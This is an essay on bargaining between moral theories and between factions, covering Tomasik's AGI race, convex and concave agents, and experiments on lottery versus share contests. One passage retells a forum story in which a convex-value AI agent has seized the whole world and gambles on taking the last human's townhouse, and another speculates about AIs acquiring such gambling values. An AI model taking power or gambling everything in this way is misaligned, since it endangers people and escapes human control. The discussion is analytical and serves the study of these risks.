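Lloyd then makes the health theory concave, so that it assigns a value of √(h/100) to a guaranteed h percent of the budget for health. The future theory stays linear and assigns the same split a value of 1 − h/100. Under random dictatorship, there is a 60 percent chance that the whole budget goes to health, which the health theory values at 1, and a 40 percent chance that it all goes to the future, which the health theory values at 0. The expected value is therefore 0.6 for the health theory and 0.4 for the future theory.

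On the health theory, a guaranteed 36 percent is as good as the draw, because √0.36 = 0.6, so its representative accepts any larger guaranteed share. The future representative accepts any guaranteed health share below 60 percent. Every division between these limits is better than the draw on both theories, so the representatives now have something to bargain over.

The Nash solution picks one of these divisions. Writing s for √(h/100), it maximises

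(s − 0.6)^0.6 × (0.6 − s²)^0.4

Setting the slope of the logarithm to zero gives 0.6/(s − 0.6) = 0.8s/(0.6 − s²), which simplifies to 1.4s² − 0.48s − 0.36 = 0. The positive solution is s ≈ 0.707, so h ≈ 49.9. This agrees with Lloyd's statement that J would spend only half of her money on health. Compared with the draw, this split raises the value from 0.60 to about 0.71 on the health theory and from 0.40 to about 0.50 on the future theory.

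Lloyd cites Proposition 1 to show that the anti-utopia version also has this implication. But the proposition covers two basic options joined by a straight frontier, and here the health theory's concave value makes the frontier curve. With both disagreement values at zero, the formula maximises s^0.6 × (1 − s²)^0.4, which gives h = 300/7, or about 43. One half is therefore the wrong figure for that version, but the correction strengthens his objection because the health theory gets even less.

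Lloyd objects that a theory should not lose influence because it is cautious. The health theory still has 60 percent of J's credence, but under random dictatorship its share falls by about ten points because its representative will give up money to avoid the risk of getting none. Lloyd sees no reason why what J ought to do should depend on that caution.

The cautious theory gains from the deal if the alternative is the draw. But J controls the whole budget, so she could just as well treat a guaranteed 60/40 split as the alternative.

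### Starting from a guaranteed share

Lloyd's own proposal starts from the guaranteed split. He treats each theory as owning a share of J's money equal to her credence in it, and lets the theories trade. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, independently suggested a similar scheme of internal bargaining, which also divides resources in proportion to credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues develop the idea into their Moral Marketplace Theory. The theories' representatives may make any deal that benefits both, and the Nash formula determines the terms. If they make no deal, each spends its share on its favourite cause.

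Whether the starting point is a guaranteed 60 percent of the budget or a 60 percent chance of all of it makes no difference when value is linear, but it matters a lot when value is concave on the health theory. The table shows the average percentage of the budget that goes to health.

| Disagreement point | Both theories linear | Health theory concave |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value for each theory | 60 | 43 |
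| Random dictatorship | 60 | 50 |
| Sure 60/40 split | 60 | 60 |

The bottom row stays at 60 because the sure split already lies on the curved frontier, so a cautious representative doesn't have to give up anything to avoid risk. Any change that gives more to future generations is worse on the health theory, and exposing the health theory to a gamble can only lower its value.

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend proportional giving partly because they find it intuitively right for a donor choosing between deworming pills and local soup kitchens, and they think many others agree. They also note that large donors seem to use something like it. Open Philanthropy, which distributes money for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, spreads its funding across "worldviews" that combine moral and factual positions. This shows that the practice is influential but hardly that it is correct, and the paper calls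 the stated rationale somewhat imprecise.

Their other arguments don't require the reader to share the intuition. The marketplace needs no common scale for the theories. Multiplying one theory's values by a million leaves the outcome unchanged, so a theory J barely believes can't take over her budget just because it assigns enormous stakes. They also argue that a morally uncertain person should seek a good compromise between theories, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness selects the best gamble. But they acknowledge that their theory builds in proportional division as the default. It can explain when a donor should depart from 60/40, but someone who doubts that theories are entitled to shares at all will need a further argument.

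An equal split and a lottery can be tied while a third option is better than both. Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and a theory on which creating people is wrong. Donations to a fertility charity and a contraception charity cancel out, so splitting her budget equally between them is worth 0 on both theories. Drawing lots for the whole budget is also worth 0 in expectation on both, since each has an equal chance of +10 and −10. Spending the whole budget on malaria prevention, however, is worth 3 on both theories, so their representatives agree to fund that instead.

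In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they consider it an open question which approach is better, though they still worry that bargaining will sometimes recommend randomising.

When J can divide the budget, the marketplace avoids this worry by starting from the sure split. When she can't, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to J's credence in that theory. In their test case, someone has 10 percent credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. The representatives have no deal to make, so the lottery would give a 10 percent chance that the person pushes him. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another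 finds it "wildly unattractive".

Lloyd uses the same rule but holds a separate draw for each indivisible unit. If J had ten equal grants to award, the chance that future generations received none would be about 0.6 percent, compared with 60 percent in a single draw. Linear theories are still indifferent to the number of draws, but Lloyd welcomes many small draws because they come close to a proportional division.

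The 2025 paper also includes a version without a draw, in which the donor takes whichever option would have been most likely to win. J would then give an indivisible budget to health, which is worth only 100 on the future theory, compared with 260 for the draw.

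## Two factions contending for the future

Tomasik opens his essay on compromise with two factions that could actually fight each other, unlike the theories in J's head that bargain over her budget. Deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including all the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to drastically reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most of their habitat. The factions are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and Tomasik supposes that the winner can impose its values on every part of the universe humanity could ever reach.

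Each faction rates complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0. They are equally strong, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the race is worth 50 to each.

But the ecologists may value the diversity of species more than the number of organisms, and large, majestic animals more than termites. The welfarists could therefore offer to remove 60 percent of suffering wild animals, starting with the ones the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some members of every species and add robot animals and simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60 percent as good as winning. The welfarists would also get 60 percent of what they want, so both factions would do better than in the race.

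The gain comes from choosing which animals to remove. If the ecologists had cared equally about every animal and nothing else, removing 60 percent of the animals would have left them with a value of 40, and the two factions' values would have added up to 100, as they do in the race.

### The shape of the frontier

Tomasik plots one faction's value against the other's. A straight line shows the race: if the welfarists' chance of winning is q, they expect 100q and the ecologists expect 100(1 − q). A curve above the line shows the frontier. For illustration he uses the formula

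E = 100 − W²/100

where W is the welfarists' value and E the ecologists'. If the welfarists get 50, the ecologists can have 75. If the welfarists get 60, the ecologists can have 64, so the deal worth 60 to each lies slightly inside the curve, and with a little more ingenuity both could have had about 62. Every point on the curve that gives the welfarists between 50 and about 71 is better than the race for both factions.

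The range shifts with the odds. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, the race is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. Tomasik applies the Nash formula using a table in steps of two and gets about 88 and 34, or more precisely, using calculus, 88.9 and 33.3. The weaker faction gets much less than the stronger one, but both get more than they would expect from the race.

If the frontier is straight, it coincides with the line for the race. Tomasik's example is a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser. Neither has any use for the other's product, and both are risk-neutral. He says in a footnote that they are indifferent between a guaranteed two-thirds to one-third split and a race with the same odds.

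A frontier can bow outwards even if both factions value resources linearly. Tomasik imagines paperclip makers, who need planets for their iron and carbon, competing with a faction that needs the energy of stars to run happy simulations. Suppose the paperclip makers value all the planets at 75 and all the stars at 25, and the other faction does the reverse. An equal split of everything is worth 50 to each faction, and so is a coin toss for everything. If the paperclip makers take the planets and the other faction takes the stars, each gets 75.

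This swap is 25 points better than either the toss or the equal split, so it doesn't break the tie between them. But it gives the factions a practical reason to begin with a split, because a faction that has lost a toss for everything has nothing left to swap.

### What linear views can gain from trade

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trade between moral views to do a great deal of good when the views differ in how much they value additional resources. Suppose most people want a future that is good by common-sense standards, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Both groups would come very close to the best future by their own standards, because the majority would gain little from a second galaxy.

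Two groups whose values are linear in resources can't make this bargain, because each values an additional unit of resources as much as the last. In a forum post about the essay, Will MacAskill says that positive-sum trade seems "a lot less likely" between such groups, and he worries that they will be common once people have satisfied their other wants. The reason given in the essay is that each view probably has one very specific best use for every unit of matter. The best arrangement under one view is therefore likely to be nearly worthless under the other, and a compromise may be poor under both.

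The exception is a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that serves both views. Hedonists care only about bliss, and some of their rivals care mainly about wisdom, so the two might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If these beings achieved 90 percent of the value possible on each view, both groups would do better than under an equal split, which gives each 50 percent. If they achieved only 40 percent, both groups would do better with the equal split.

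People whose views look alike may have the least to trade with each other. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie and Bob agree that spiritual worship matters but worship different deities, and nobody can worship both at once. Either would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

Tomasik's more everyday example of a hybrid is a staple that holds paperclips inside it. Suppose that matter used this way yields as many staples as it would if it all went into ordinary staples, and half as many paperclips as it would if it all went into paperclips. The staple faction has a one-third chance of winning everything, and by default it would not include paperclips. If it offers to include them, it can ask for more than a third of the resources in return. If it takes a share s, the paperclip faction gets (1 − s) + s/2 = 1 − s/2, which is more than the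 two thirds that faction expects from a race as long as s is below two thirds.

Even here, a guaranteed division has no advantage over a draw. If the factions divide the resources equally and the staple faction includes the paperclips, the paperclip faction gets 0.75 and the staple faction gets 0.5. If they instead toss a coin for everything, and the staple faction promises to include the paperclips if it wins, the expected values are again 0.75 and 0.5. The gain comes from the design of the staple. (The division may be easier to enforce, since after a toss the loser has to trust the winner.)

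Moorhouse and MacAskill's pessimism about linear views is most justified if both factions want matter and energy of any kind, wherever it is. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also list different tastes in natural resources and in location among the reasons for trade, and two linear factions that differ in these ways can gain a lot by trading, as in the swap of planets for stars.

Suppose that is so, and that no hybrid exists. Each faction gets 50 from an equal division, and the best deal it can find is also worth 50, so compromise gains the factions nothing. That alone doesn't give them a reason to gamble for everything instead. A faction would prefer the gamble only if it were worth more than 50, and the lack of a good deal doesn't raise the gamble's value.

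Tomasik's essay mostly contrasts two kinds of agent. Those with diminishing returns gain from compromise, and those with increasing returns would rather not compromise at all. A linear agent is on the boundary between the two and neither gains nor loses from compromise. A hasty reader may mistakenly group it with the agents that refuse, because it doesn't have diminishing returns.

### A mind worth the square of its size

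Tomasik illustrates increasing returns with an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Let M be the amount of matter within reach. A single brain made from all of it is worth M², so a 50% chance of building that brain is worth M²/2. A guaranteed half of the matter makes a brain worth only (M/2)² = M²/4. The agent therefore values the gamble twice as much as the equal split.

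The sure equivalent shows how large a share would change the agent's mind. Suppose a party's value for a share x is x^k. A chance p of everything is worth p, because everything is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. A guaranteed share s is worth s^k. The two are equal when s^k = p, which gives

s = p^(1/k)

For the square-law agent with an even chance, s is √0.5, the 71 percent already calculated for a coin toss.

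| Value of a share x | 10 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of x | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| x | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| x squared | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| x cubed | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| x to the tenth power | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Weak convex parties ask for the most relative to their chance of winning. A square-law party with a 90 percent chance of winning will settle for 95 percent of the future. With a 10 percent chance, it wants nearly a third, more than three times the 10 percent a linear party would accept.

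*All About Concave and Convex Agents* considers an agent whose value doubles with every extra unit of resources. If there are 100 units, a coin toss for all of them is worth about half of 2^100, which is 2^99, so the agent would need about 99 units for certain to give up the toss. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of all 100 is worth about as much to the agent as 90 units for certain.

The essay includes a story about such an agent, which has taken the whole world except for one townhouse. The last human lives there with a bomb that will destroy the accessible universe if anyone attacks. The agent's best plan for seizing the townhouse has a 1 in 80 billion chance of working, and the agent goes ahead with it. Success would double the agent's value 300 billion times, when 37 doublings would have been enough to justify the attack.

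One commenter thinks the human was being unreasonable, because the human could have offered a draw that gave the agent slightly better odds of getting the townhouse than its attack did, on condition that the agent shut down and returned the world if it lost. The agent would have accepted and almost certainly lost. The comments also point out that the loser has little reason to honour the bet after the draw.

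Tomasik's quadratic agent may also be less extreme than it looks, because its value grows with the square of M only if all the matter goes into a single brain. Two brains of half the size are worth M²/4 each, or M²/2 together. Elsewhere in the essay, Tomasik puts the diameter of the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, at 110 million light-years, so a signal would take at least 110 million years to cross a brain that filled it. If delays like this limit a useful brain to some size m, an agent with much more matter can only build more brains. M/m brains worth m² each have a total value of m × M, which is linear in M. An agent with quadratic values about brains could thus have nearly linear values about galaxies, and be nearly indifferent between a proportional lottery for galaxies and an equal split of them.

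### Which pairs would gamble

Whether two factions should toss a coin for everything depends on the sum of their sure equivalents, where a faction's sure equivalent is the guaranteed share of the resources that it values as much as the toss. If the sum is less than 1, some sure split gives each faction more than its sure equivalent, so both prefer that split to the toss. If the sum is more than 1, every sure split leaves at least one faction worse off than the toss would.

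| Pair | Shares needed | Total | Toss or split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-law and square-law | 0.71 + 0.71 | 1.41 | Toss |
| Square-law and linear | 0.71 + 0.50 | 1.21 | Toss |
| Linear and linear | 0.50 + 0.50 | 1.00 | Tie |
| Square-law and square-root | 0.71 + 0.25 | 0.96 | Split |
| Linear and square-root | 0.50 + 0.25 | 0.75 | Split |
| Square-root and square-root | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.50 | Split |

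Two square-law factions, which value a share of the future at the square of its size, both prefer a coin toss for everything to an equal split. *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (Lauzier, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends the point to any number of parties with convex value. With six square-law parties, a guaranteed sixth is worth 1/36 to each, while a one-in-six chance of everything is worth 1/6.

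The argument applies to any starting division, equal or not. A lottery for the whole, in which each party's chance of winning equals its current share, makes every convex party better off. If the total is fixed and the parties can use a random device, the outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing are exactly those in which one party takes everything. This result requires a floor, a point at which a party has nothing left to stake. Without one, the parties would keep making larger bets with each other.

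On Tomasik's diagram, when each faction's value grows with the square of its share, the guaranteed splits form a curve below the straight line, and an equal split gives each faction 25. Lotteries bring the factions back up to the line, so a straight frontier doesn't prove that the factions are linear. They are indifferent between the lottery and the split only if the guaranteed splits also lie on the frontier.

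A square-law faction and a linear one can agree to toss a fair coin for everything instead of splitting it equally. The linear faction's expected value is 0.5 either way, and it may even demand better odds in return for agreeing. The square-law faction would trade its guaranteed half for any chance above 25 percent of getting everything. If they settle on 40 percent, the square-law faction's expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.40 and the linear faction's rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The linear faction now strictly prefers the lottery, but only because it gets a 60 percent chance of everything in exchange for a 50 percent share.

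The case is closer when a square-law faction faces a square-root one. To match the toss, they need 71 percent and 25 percent of the resources respectively, which leaves about 4 percent to bargain over. If the square-law faction takes 0.72 of the resources and the square-root faction takes 0.28, their values are 0.72² ≈ 0.52 and √0.28 ≈ 0.53. Both do better than with the toss, so a lottery isn't always the right choice when one faction is convex.

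They can do better still by combining the lottery with the split. Suppose they hold a draw that the square-law faction has a two-thirds chance of winning. If it wins, it takes eight ninths of the resources and the square-root faction gets one ninth. If the square-root faction wins, it takes everything. The square-law faction expects 2/3 × (8/9)² ≈ 0.53, and the square-root faction expects 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 = 5/9, or about 0.56. Both figures are higher than under the split. The square-root faction mainly fears ending up with nothing, and a ninth of the resources removes most of that fear, so the square-law faction can gamble for most of the rest.

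Factions with different attitudes to risk can also trade when nobody knows how much there will be to share. In *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, two friends are equally likely to receive 10 gold pieces each or 40 each. Amicus values gold at the square root of the amount, and Vespasian values it at the square. They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus some gold if they turn out poor, and that Amicus will give Vespasian the same amount if they turn out rich. If that amount is 5 pieces, Amicus's expected value rises from 4.74 to 4.89 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,025.

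Similar bets can help two convex factions. Lauzier and colleagues consider a total that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and two parties who value an amount x at 3x² and 4x³. The whole total is worth 1 on average to either party, so a lottery that gives them 40 and 60 percent chances of winning it is worth 0.40 and 0.60 to them. If the first party instead takes everything when the total is below three quarters, and the second when it is above, they get 0.42 and 0.68. The largest totals go to the more convex party, which gains the most from them. One commenter on the essay about Amicus and Vespasian proposes the same deal at a larger scale, in which the more convex agent gives up its share of small universes for a bigger share of large ones.

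### A project with a minimum size

A faction can prefer the lottery at some odds even if its value function is not convex everywhere. Suppose it wants to build something that is worthless with less than 60 percent of the resources and worth x with any share x of 60 percent or more. Half the resources are then worth nothing to it, while a 50 percent chance of everything is worth 0.5. A 70 percent share and a 70 percent chance of everything are both worth 0.7, so the faction is indifferent between them. It prefers the lottery only when its proportional share would be less than 60 percent.

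A weak faction is in the worst position. A guaranteed 10 percent is useless to it, but a 10 percent chance of everything is worth a tenth as much as having everything. Needing to spend a fixed amount of time or money, such as the time it takes to research a donation, can create the same preference for a lottery on a much smaller scale.

The faction needs only a chance of getting past the threshold, so it doesn't have to gamble for everything. A five-in-six chance of 60 percent is worth 0.5 to it, the same as an even chance of the whole, and a guaranteed 60 percent is worth 0.6. A square-root rival would agree to give it a guaranteed 60 percent, because the remaining 40 percent is worth 0.63 to that rival, compared with 0.5 from a coin toss, but a linear rival would refuse because it would get only 0.4. If both factions have projects of this kind, they can't both have 60 percent, so a lottery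 is the only fair way for either to build anything.

### How common is convex value?

Tomasik thinks agents like his quadratic one are rare but doesn't say why, and he still advises caution about the possibility. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* gives a general reason for the rarity. Agents do the best thing available first, and the best things tend to run out, so each further unit of resources goes to something less valuable. On this argument, concave value should be normal in any world where good projects are limited.

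Great wealth may change that. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a very rich civilisation would spend most of its resources on whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns, including linear "or even strictly convex" ones. Suppose someone gets 2√c in utility from spending c on comfort and 0.1 from each unit spent on a linear goal. The first 100 units go to comfort, because each adds more than 0.1. The rest go to the linear goal, which receives 99.99 percent of a million-unit budget. Now add a convex preference worth a millionth of the square of the amount spent on it. It hardly affects how a poor person spends, but above roughly 100,000 units it takes nearly the whole budget, so the same person would be cautious when poor and eager to gamble when rich.

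The argument shows that convex preferences would matter a lot if people had them, but it gives no reason to think that people do. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention convex preferences only in passing, and most of their examples are linear.

Lauzier and colleagues report that most people are cautious about gains of moderate or high probability but seek risk when facing losses, citing evidence that includes a review of 136 studies and a Chinese sample of 109,658 people. In one experiment they describe, subjects preferred to share risks when they stood to gain and to gamble when they stood to lose. A faction that believes the whole future is rightfully its own might see getting half as a loss, and so might gamble for reasons that have little to do with how it values a second galaxy. But these studies mostly concern ordinary sums of money, which are very different from a share of the universe.

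Lottery tickets are weaker evidence of convex values than they seem. People tend to seek risk when a gain is unlikely, even if they are cautious about likelier gains, and Lauzier and colleagues point out that expected utility theory can't explain why risk attitudes would depend on the probabilities in this way. Buying a ticket may therefore reflect how someone treats small chances. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* also estimates that people spend ten times as much on welfare, which spreads money out, as on lottery tickets, which concentrate it. A refusal to divide something doesn't have to come from convex values either. Tomasik notes that offering people money for a sacred value can make them less willing to compromise, although they may trade one sacred value for another.

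The forum essay leaves open whether artificial agents would have convex values. Its author suggests that developers might make rewards grow more and more steeply, so that a system keeps responding to small improvements after it has found the easy ones, and that this could produce convex value. In the comments, after looking at an example of rising rewards from industrial optimisation, the author judges this quite unlikely. Another commenter thinks that most goals people would give an AI require concave behaviour anyway.

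Convex agents that gamble with each other can leave one powerful survivor, even if most of them are ruined. Economists long assumed that gambling would ruin risk seekers, whom the economist Alfred Marshall dismissed in 1890 as having a "restless, feverish character". A commenter on the forum essay similarly argues that convex agents nearly always destroy themselves by taking insane risks, so one will almost never have to bargain with a powerful one. That is right if they gamble like the agent in the townhouse story, which destroys what it fails to win. But when they gamble with each other, the winners take what the losers had. Suppose 1,024 convex factions of equal size pair off and toss coins for everything they own, and the winners keep pairing off. After ten rounds, one faction owns everything the 1,024 had at the start, and the rest have nothing.

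## Contests for a prize and contests for a share

The lotteries so far have had fixed odds. In a contest, the parties can improve their odds by spending more, as firms do in a patent race and lobbyists do when they compete for a government favour. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of such contests in 1980. Two parties compete for a prize worth 100. The first spends x and the second spends y, and neither gets its money back. The first receives the fraction x/(x + y) of the prize, and the second receives the rest.

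In a *lottery contest*, the fraction is the party's chance of winning the whole prize, as if each unit of spending bought one ticket. In a *share contest*, it is the portion of the prize that the party receives. These correspond to the proportional lottery and the sure split, except that the parties' spending now determines the chances or shares. A risk-neutral party with linear value should spend the same amount in both, and several experiments have tested whether people do.

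### Why each party spends 25

In either form, a party that spends x can expect

100·x/(x + y) − x

In the share contest, the party gets exactly this amount. In the lottery contest, it gains 100 − x if it wins and loses x if it doesn't, and the formula gives the average. A risk-neutral party with linear value cares only about the average, so the same x is best in both contests.

One more unit of spending costs a party 1 and raises its expected winnings by 100y/(x + y)², an amount that shrinks as its own spending, x, grows. The party should keep spending until this gain falls to 1. If both parties spend the same amount, the gain is 100x/(2x)² = 25/x, which equals 1 when x = 25. This is a *Nash equilibrium*: neither party can do better by changing only its own spending. Each expects to win 50 and spends 25, so its expected net gain is 25. With N identical parties and a prize V, each party spends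 V(N − 1)/N² in equilibrium.

Both parties end a share contest 25 ahead, while a lottery contest leaves the winner 75 ahead and the loser 25 behind. If they had agreed to spend nothing and either divide the prize equally or toss a coin for it, each would have expected 50. Competing costs them half the prize together, but the cost is the same in both forms, so it gives neither party a reason to prefer one.

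The lottery half of this result depends on risk neutrality. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, point out that the equilibrium of a share contest is the same whatever the parties' attitudes to risk. Once a party knows what its rivals will spend, its own spending determines its share. In a lottery contest, a risk-averse party may spend a different amount than a risk-neutral one.

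### Spending in the laboratory

People usually spend more than the model predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 experiments on lottery contests. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72 percent. With two parties and a prize of 100, that would mean each spends 43 instead of 25. In some experiments, people lost money on average.

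To test whether people like lotteries, researchers need to compare spending in lottery contests and share contests under the same conditions. Overspending in lottery contests alone doesn't show such a preference, because people may overspend in share contests too.

Chowdhury and his co-authors did this with 144 students, who played 30 rounds in groups of four for a prize of 80 "francs", a laboratory currency. Each student played only one version of the contest. When each unit bid cost one franc, the average bid was slightly higher in the lottery contest than in the share contest, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The difference was large and significant in another version, where the cost was the bid squared, divided by 30, which left the equilibrium bid at 15 but made high bids very expensive. The rising cost reduced the average bid in the share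 contest but not in the lottery contest. It stopped the highest lottery bids but also made small bids cheap, which Chowdhury and his colleagues suggest drew in people who would otherwise have stayed out.

In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) had 144 undergraduates play 20 rounds of each form in pairs for 100 francs. They multiplied each bid by a random number to get the player's performance, since effort in real contests doesn't translate perfectly into results. Half the students faced a wide range of random numbers and half a narrower one. Both groups bid significantly more in the lottery contest.

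The cost of a bid in this experiment was its square divided by 100, so the average bids understate how much the players wasted. With the narrower range, players earned an average of 19.7 francs a round after costs in the lottery contest and 27.1 in the share contest. Since the average player receives half the prize, they must have spent about 30 francs in the lottery contest and 23 in the share contest, compared with 12 in equilibrium. Lottery earnings varied about three times as much as share earnings.

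In the third comparison, Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013, *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*) put 123 students into fixed groups of three for 60 rounds, with a prize of 1,000 points. After each round, some students learned only their own earnings, while others also learned what their rivals had spent and earned.

The table shows average bids, with standard deviations in brackets for the first two experiments. The figures for groups of three are from the last 30 rounds.

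| Experiment | Equilibrium | Lottery contest | Share contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of four, constant cost | 15 | 26.2 (24.1) | 23.0 (20.0) |
| Groups of four, rising cost | 15 | 29.0 (18.6) | 17.7 (8.6) |
| Pairs, narrower random range | 34.6 | 51.3 (20.0) | 45.2 (15.6) |
| Pairs, wider random range | 31.1 | 46.1 (17.2) | 42.4 (17.8) |
| Groups of three, own earnings only | 222 | 370 | 219 |
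| Groups of three, everyone's results | 222 | 251 | 265 |

When students in the groups of three knew only their own earnings, they overspent by two thirds in the lottery contest and hardly at all in the share contest. In 59 percent of those lottery contests, the group spent more than the prize was worth. When students saw everyone's results, overspending no longer differed significantly between the two contests. Bids within a group still varied more in the lottery contest, where the gap between the highest and lowest averaged 403 points, compared with 249 in the share contest. When students saw only their own earnings, the average gaps were 628 and 363 points.

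Fallucchi and colleagues also mention a 2006 comparison by Schmidt and co-authors in which people played only once. It found no significant difference between the forms, and people spent less than the equilibrium amount. So people often, but not always, spend more in lottery contests than in share contests.

### Paying to win nothing

Perhaps people spend more in a lottery contest because they enjoy winning. The *value of victory* is the value someone places on winning itself, beyond the resources it brings. Let w be this value as a fraction of the prize. A risk-neutral party in a two-person lottery contest then competes for something worth 100(1 + w), and the equilibrium bid rises from 25 to 25(1 + w). If this were the only cause, the median excess of 72 percent would imply that people value winning itself at 72 percent of the prize.

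Sheremeta tested the idea in 2010 by removing the prize. People first played 30 rounds of a four-person lottery contest for 120 francs. He then told them that the prize was now zero and that they would still have to pay their bids, and asked them to bid again. More than 40 percent bid something. Those who bid more when the prize was zero also tended to bid more for the 120 francs, with a correlation of 0.31.

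Cason and colleagues ran a similar test, and almost 60 percent of the students bid for a prize of zero. Many of these bids were small, and 23 percent of all the students bid no more than 10. But 15 students bid more than 60, and they bid about 9 points more than everyone else in the contests for money.

These 15 outspent the others by about as much in the share contest as in the lottery contest, which is odd because nobody wins a share contest outright. They may enjoy getting the bigger share, or they may just enjoy bidding. Across all the students, an extra 10 points bid when the prize was zero went with about 1.3 more points spent in the lottery contest and 0.7 more in the share contest. However, the two estimates are imprecise enough that the true effects could be equal.

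In a rough comparison based on the published averages, students who bid nothing for the zero prize bid only about 2 points more in the lottery contest than in the share contest, while the rest bid about 7 points more. This fits the idea that a taste for winning explains part of the gap between the two forms. But that taste can't explain most of the overspending, because students who bid nothing for the zero prize still bid about 45 in the lottery contest, where the equilibrium was about 33.

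Zero-prize bids are also an imperfect measure of a taste for winning. Sheremeta warns that people may bid because they think the experimenter expects them to. People who misunderstand the contest for money may also misunderstand the zero-prize contest, which would produce the same correlation.

### Mistakes, misjudged odds, caution and spite

Mistakes tend to raise spending when people are free to bid far above the equilibrium. Sheremeta tested this with a four-person contest in which the equilibrium bid was 22.5. People bid 29.3 on average when he gave them 60 francs to bid with, and 21.0 when he gave them 40. Random bids would have averaged 30 and 20, respectively. He cautions that the larger sum also made people richer, which could itself have raised their bids. In the experiment with pairs, people could bid anything from 0 to 100, and their average lottery bids of 46 to 51 are suspiciously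 close to the 50 that random bidding would average.

Misjudging the rival is a less promising explanation. If the rival spends y, the best reply in the two-person contest is 10√y − y. This peaks at 25, when the rival also spends 25, and is 21 when the rival spends 9 or 49. So someone who wrongly expects a very timid or very aggressive rival should spend less than 25.

Mistakes can also explain why the two forms differ, because people find it harder to learn from a lottery. Suppose a player bids 50 against a rival who bids 25. In a share contest, the player receives two thirds of the prize, finishes 16.7 ahead every time, and can discover that bidding 25 would have been better. In a lottery contest, the player finishes either 50 ahead or 50 behind, and learns little about the bid from one round. In the groups of three, a player who spent 300 points and received 250 in the share contest could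 work out that the group had spent 1,200 in total, but a lottery player could not work out the total from winning or losing.

The effect of feedback suggests that such learning problems explain much of the difference, because a taste for winning should not disappear when people learn what their rivals spent. If victory means getting the whole prize, w raises spending only in the lottery contest. If everything else that raises spending does so equally in both forms, the gap between the average bids, divided by the equilibrium bid, estimates w. The estimate is 0.21 for the groups of four with constant cost. For the groups of three, it is 0.68 when students saw only their own earnings and −0.06 when they saw everyone's.

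Distorted probabilities are a worse explanation. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's theory, people overweight small chances and underweight larger ones. Sheremeta shows that with typical values this would make people in a two-person lottery contest bid about 13 for a prize of 100 instead of 25, because each undervalues a 50% chance. Bids would exceed 25 only if w were more than 0.92. Overweighting matters in large contests, where each person's chance is small. With 15 people, the theory predicts bids of about 7, compared with an equilibrium of about 6 without distortion.

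Risk aversion also does not explain why bids were higher in the lottery contest than in the share contest. In theory, it could raise or lower spending in a lottery contest, but most experiments have found that risk-averse people spend less. In the experiment with pairs, more than 60 percent of the students made risk-averse choices between gambles and sure payments. These students bid about 6 points less than the others in the lottery contest and 3 points less in the share contest. This should have lowered lottery bids relative to share bids, but lottery bids were still higher. Loss aversion also reduces spending. Risk-seeking people, whose value is convex, might bid more in a lottery contest, but few of these students were risk-seeking.

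Spite can explain overspending but not a gap between the forms. Suppose each party subtracts b times its rival's net gain from its own. An extra unit of spending then benefits the party both by raising its own expected winnings by 100y/(x + y)² and by lowering its rival's by the same amount. The equilibrium bid becomes 25(1 + b), so b = 0.72 would produce the median excess of 72 percent. But it would produce the same excess in both forms, because this spite is linear in resources.

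The evidence on spite is mixed. Sheremeta cites an experiment in which spiteful people competed harder at a real task. In the experiment with pairs, students chose four times between equal and unequal payments to themselves and another student, such as $2 each or $3 for themselves and $1 for the other. These choices did not predict their bids in any of the contests.

Mistakes probably account for much of the overspending and much of the difference between the two forms of contest, but no single explanation fits all the results. The zero-prize bids suggest that some people also value winning itself, and valuing it even slightly can end their indifference between a lottery and a split.

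### When only sole control counts as winning

In the earlier choice between a coin toss for everything and an equal split, there is no spending. If a party values all the resources at 1 and gets an additional w from being the only one to control them, the toss gives it a half chance of 1 + w. The toss is therefore worth 0.5 + w/2, while the equal split is worth 0.5. The party prefers the toss whenever w is positive, even though it is risk-neutral and values resources linearly.

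The effect is strongest for parties that are likely to win. With a chance p of victory, the gamble is worth p(1 + w), so a party with a w of 0.25 and an 80 percent chance of winning values the gamble at 1. No division can be worth more to it than that, because giving up any of the resources means giving up the victory. A square-law party with the same chance of winning would settle for about 89 percent of the resources.

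A weaker or more cautious rival can still make a deal possible. At even odds, a party with a w of 0.25 needs 62.5 percent of the resources to give up the toss. A party with square-root value and no interest in victory needs only 25 percent, so a division can satisfy both. If both parties have linear value and at least one values victory, no division can satisfy both, because the shares they need add up to more than 100 percent.

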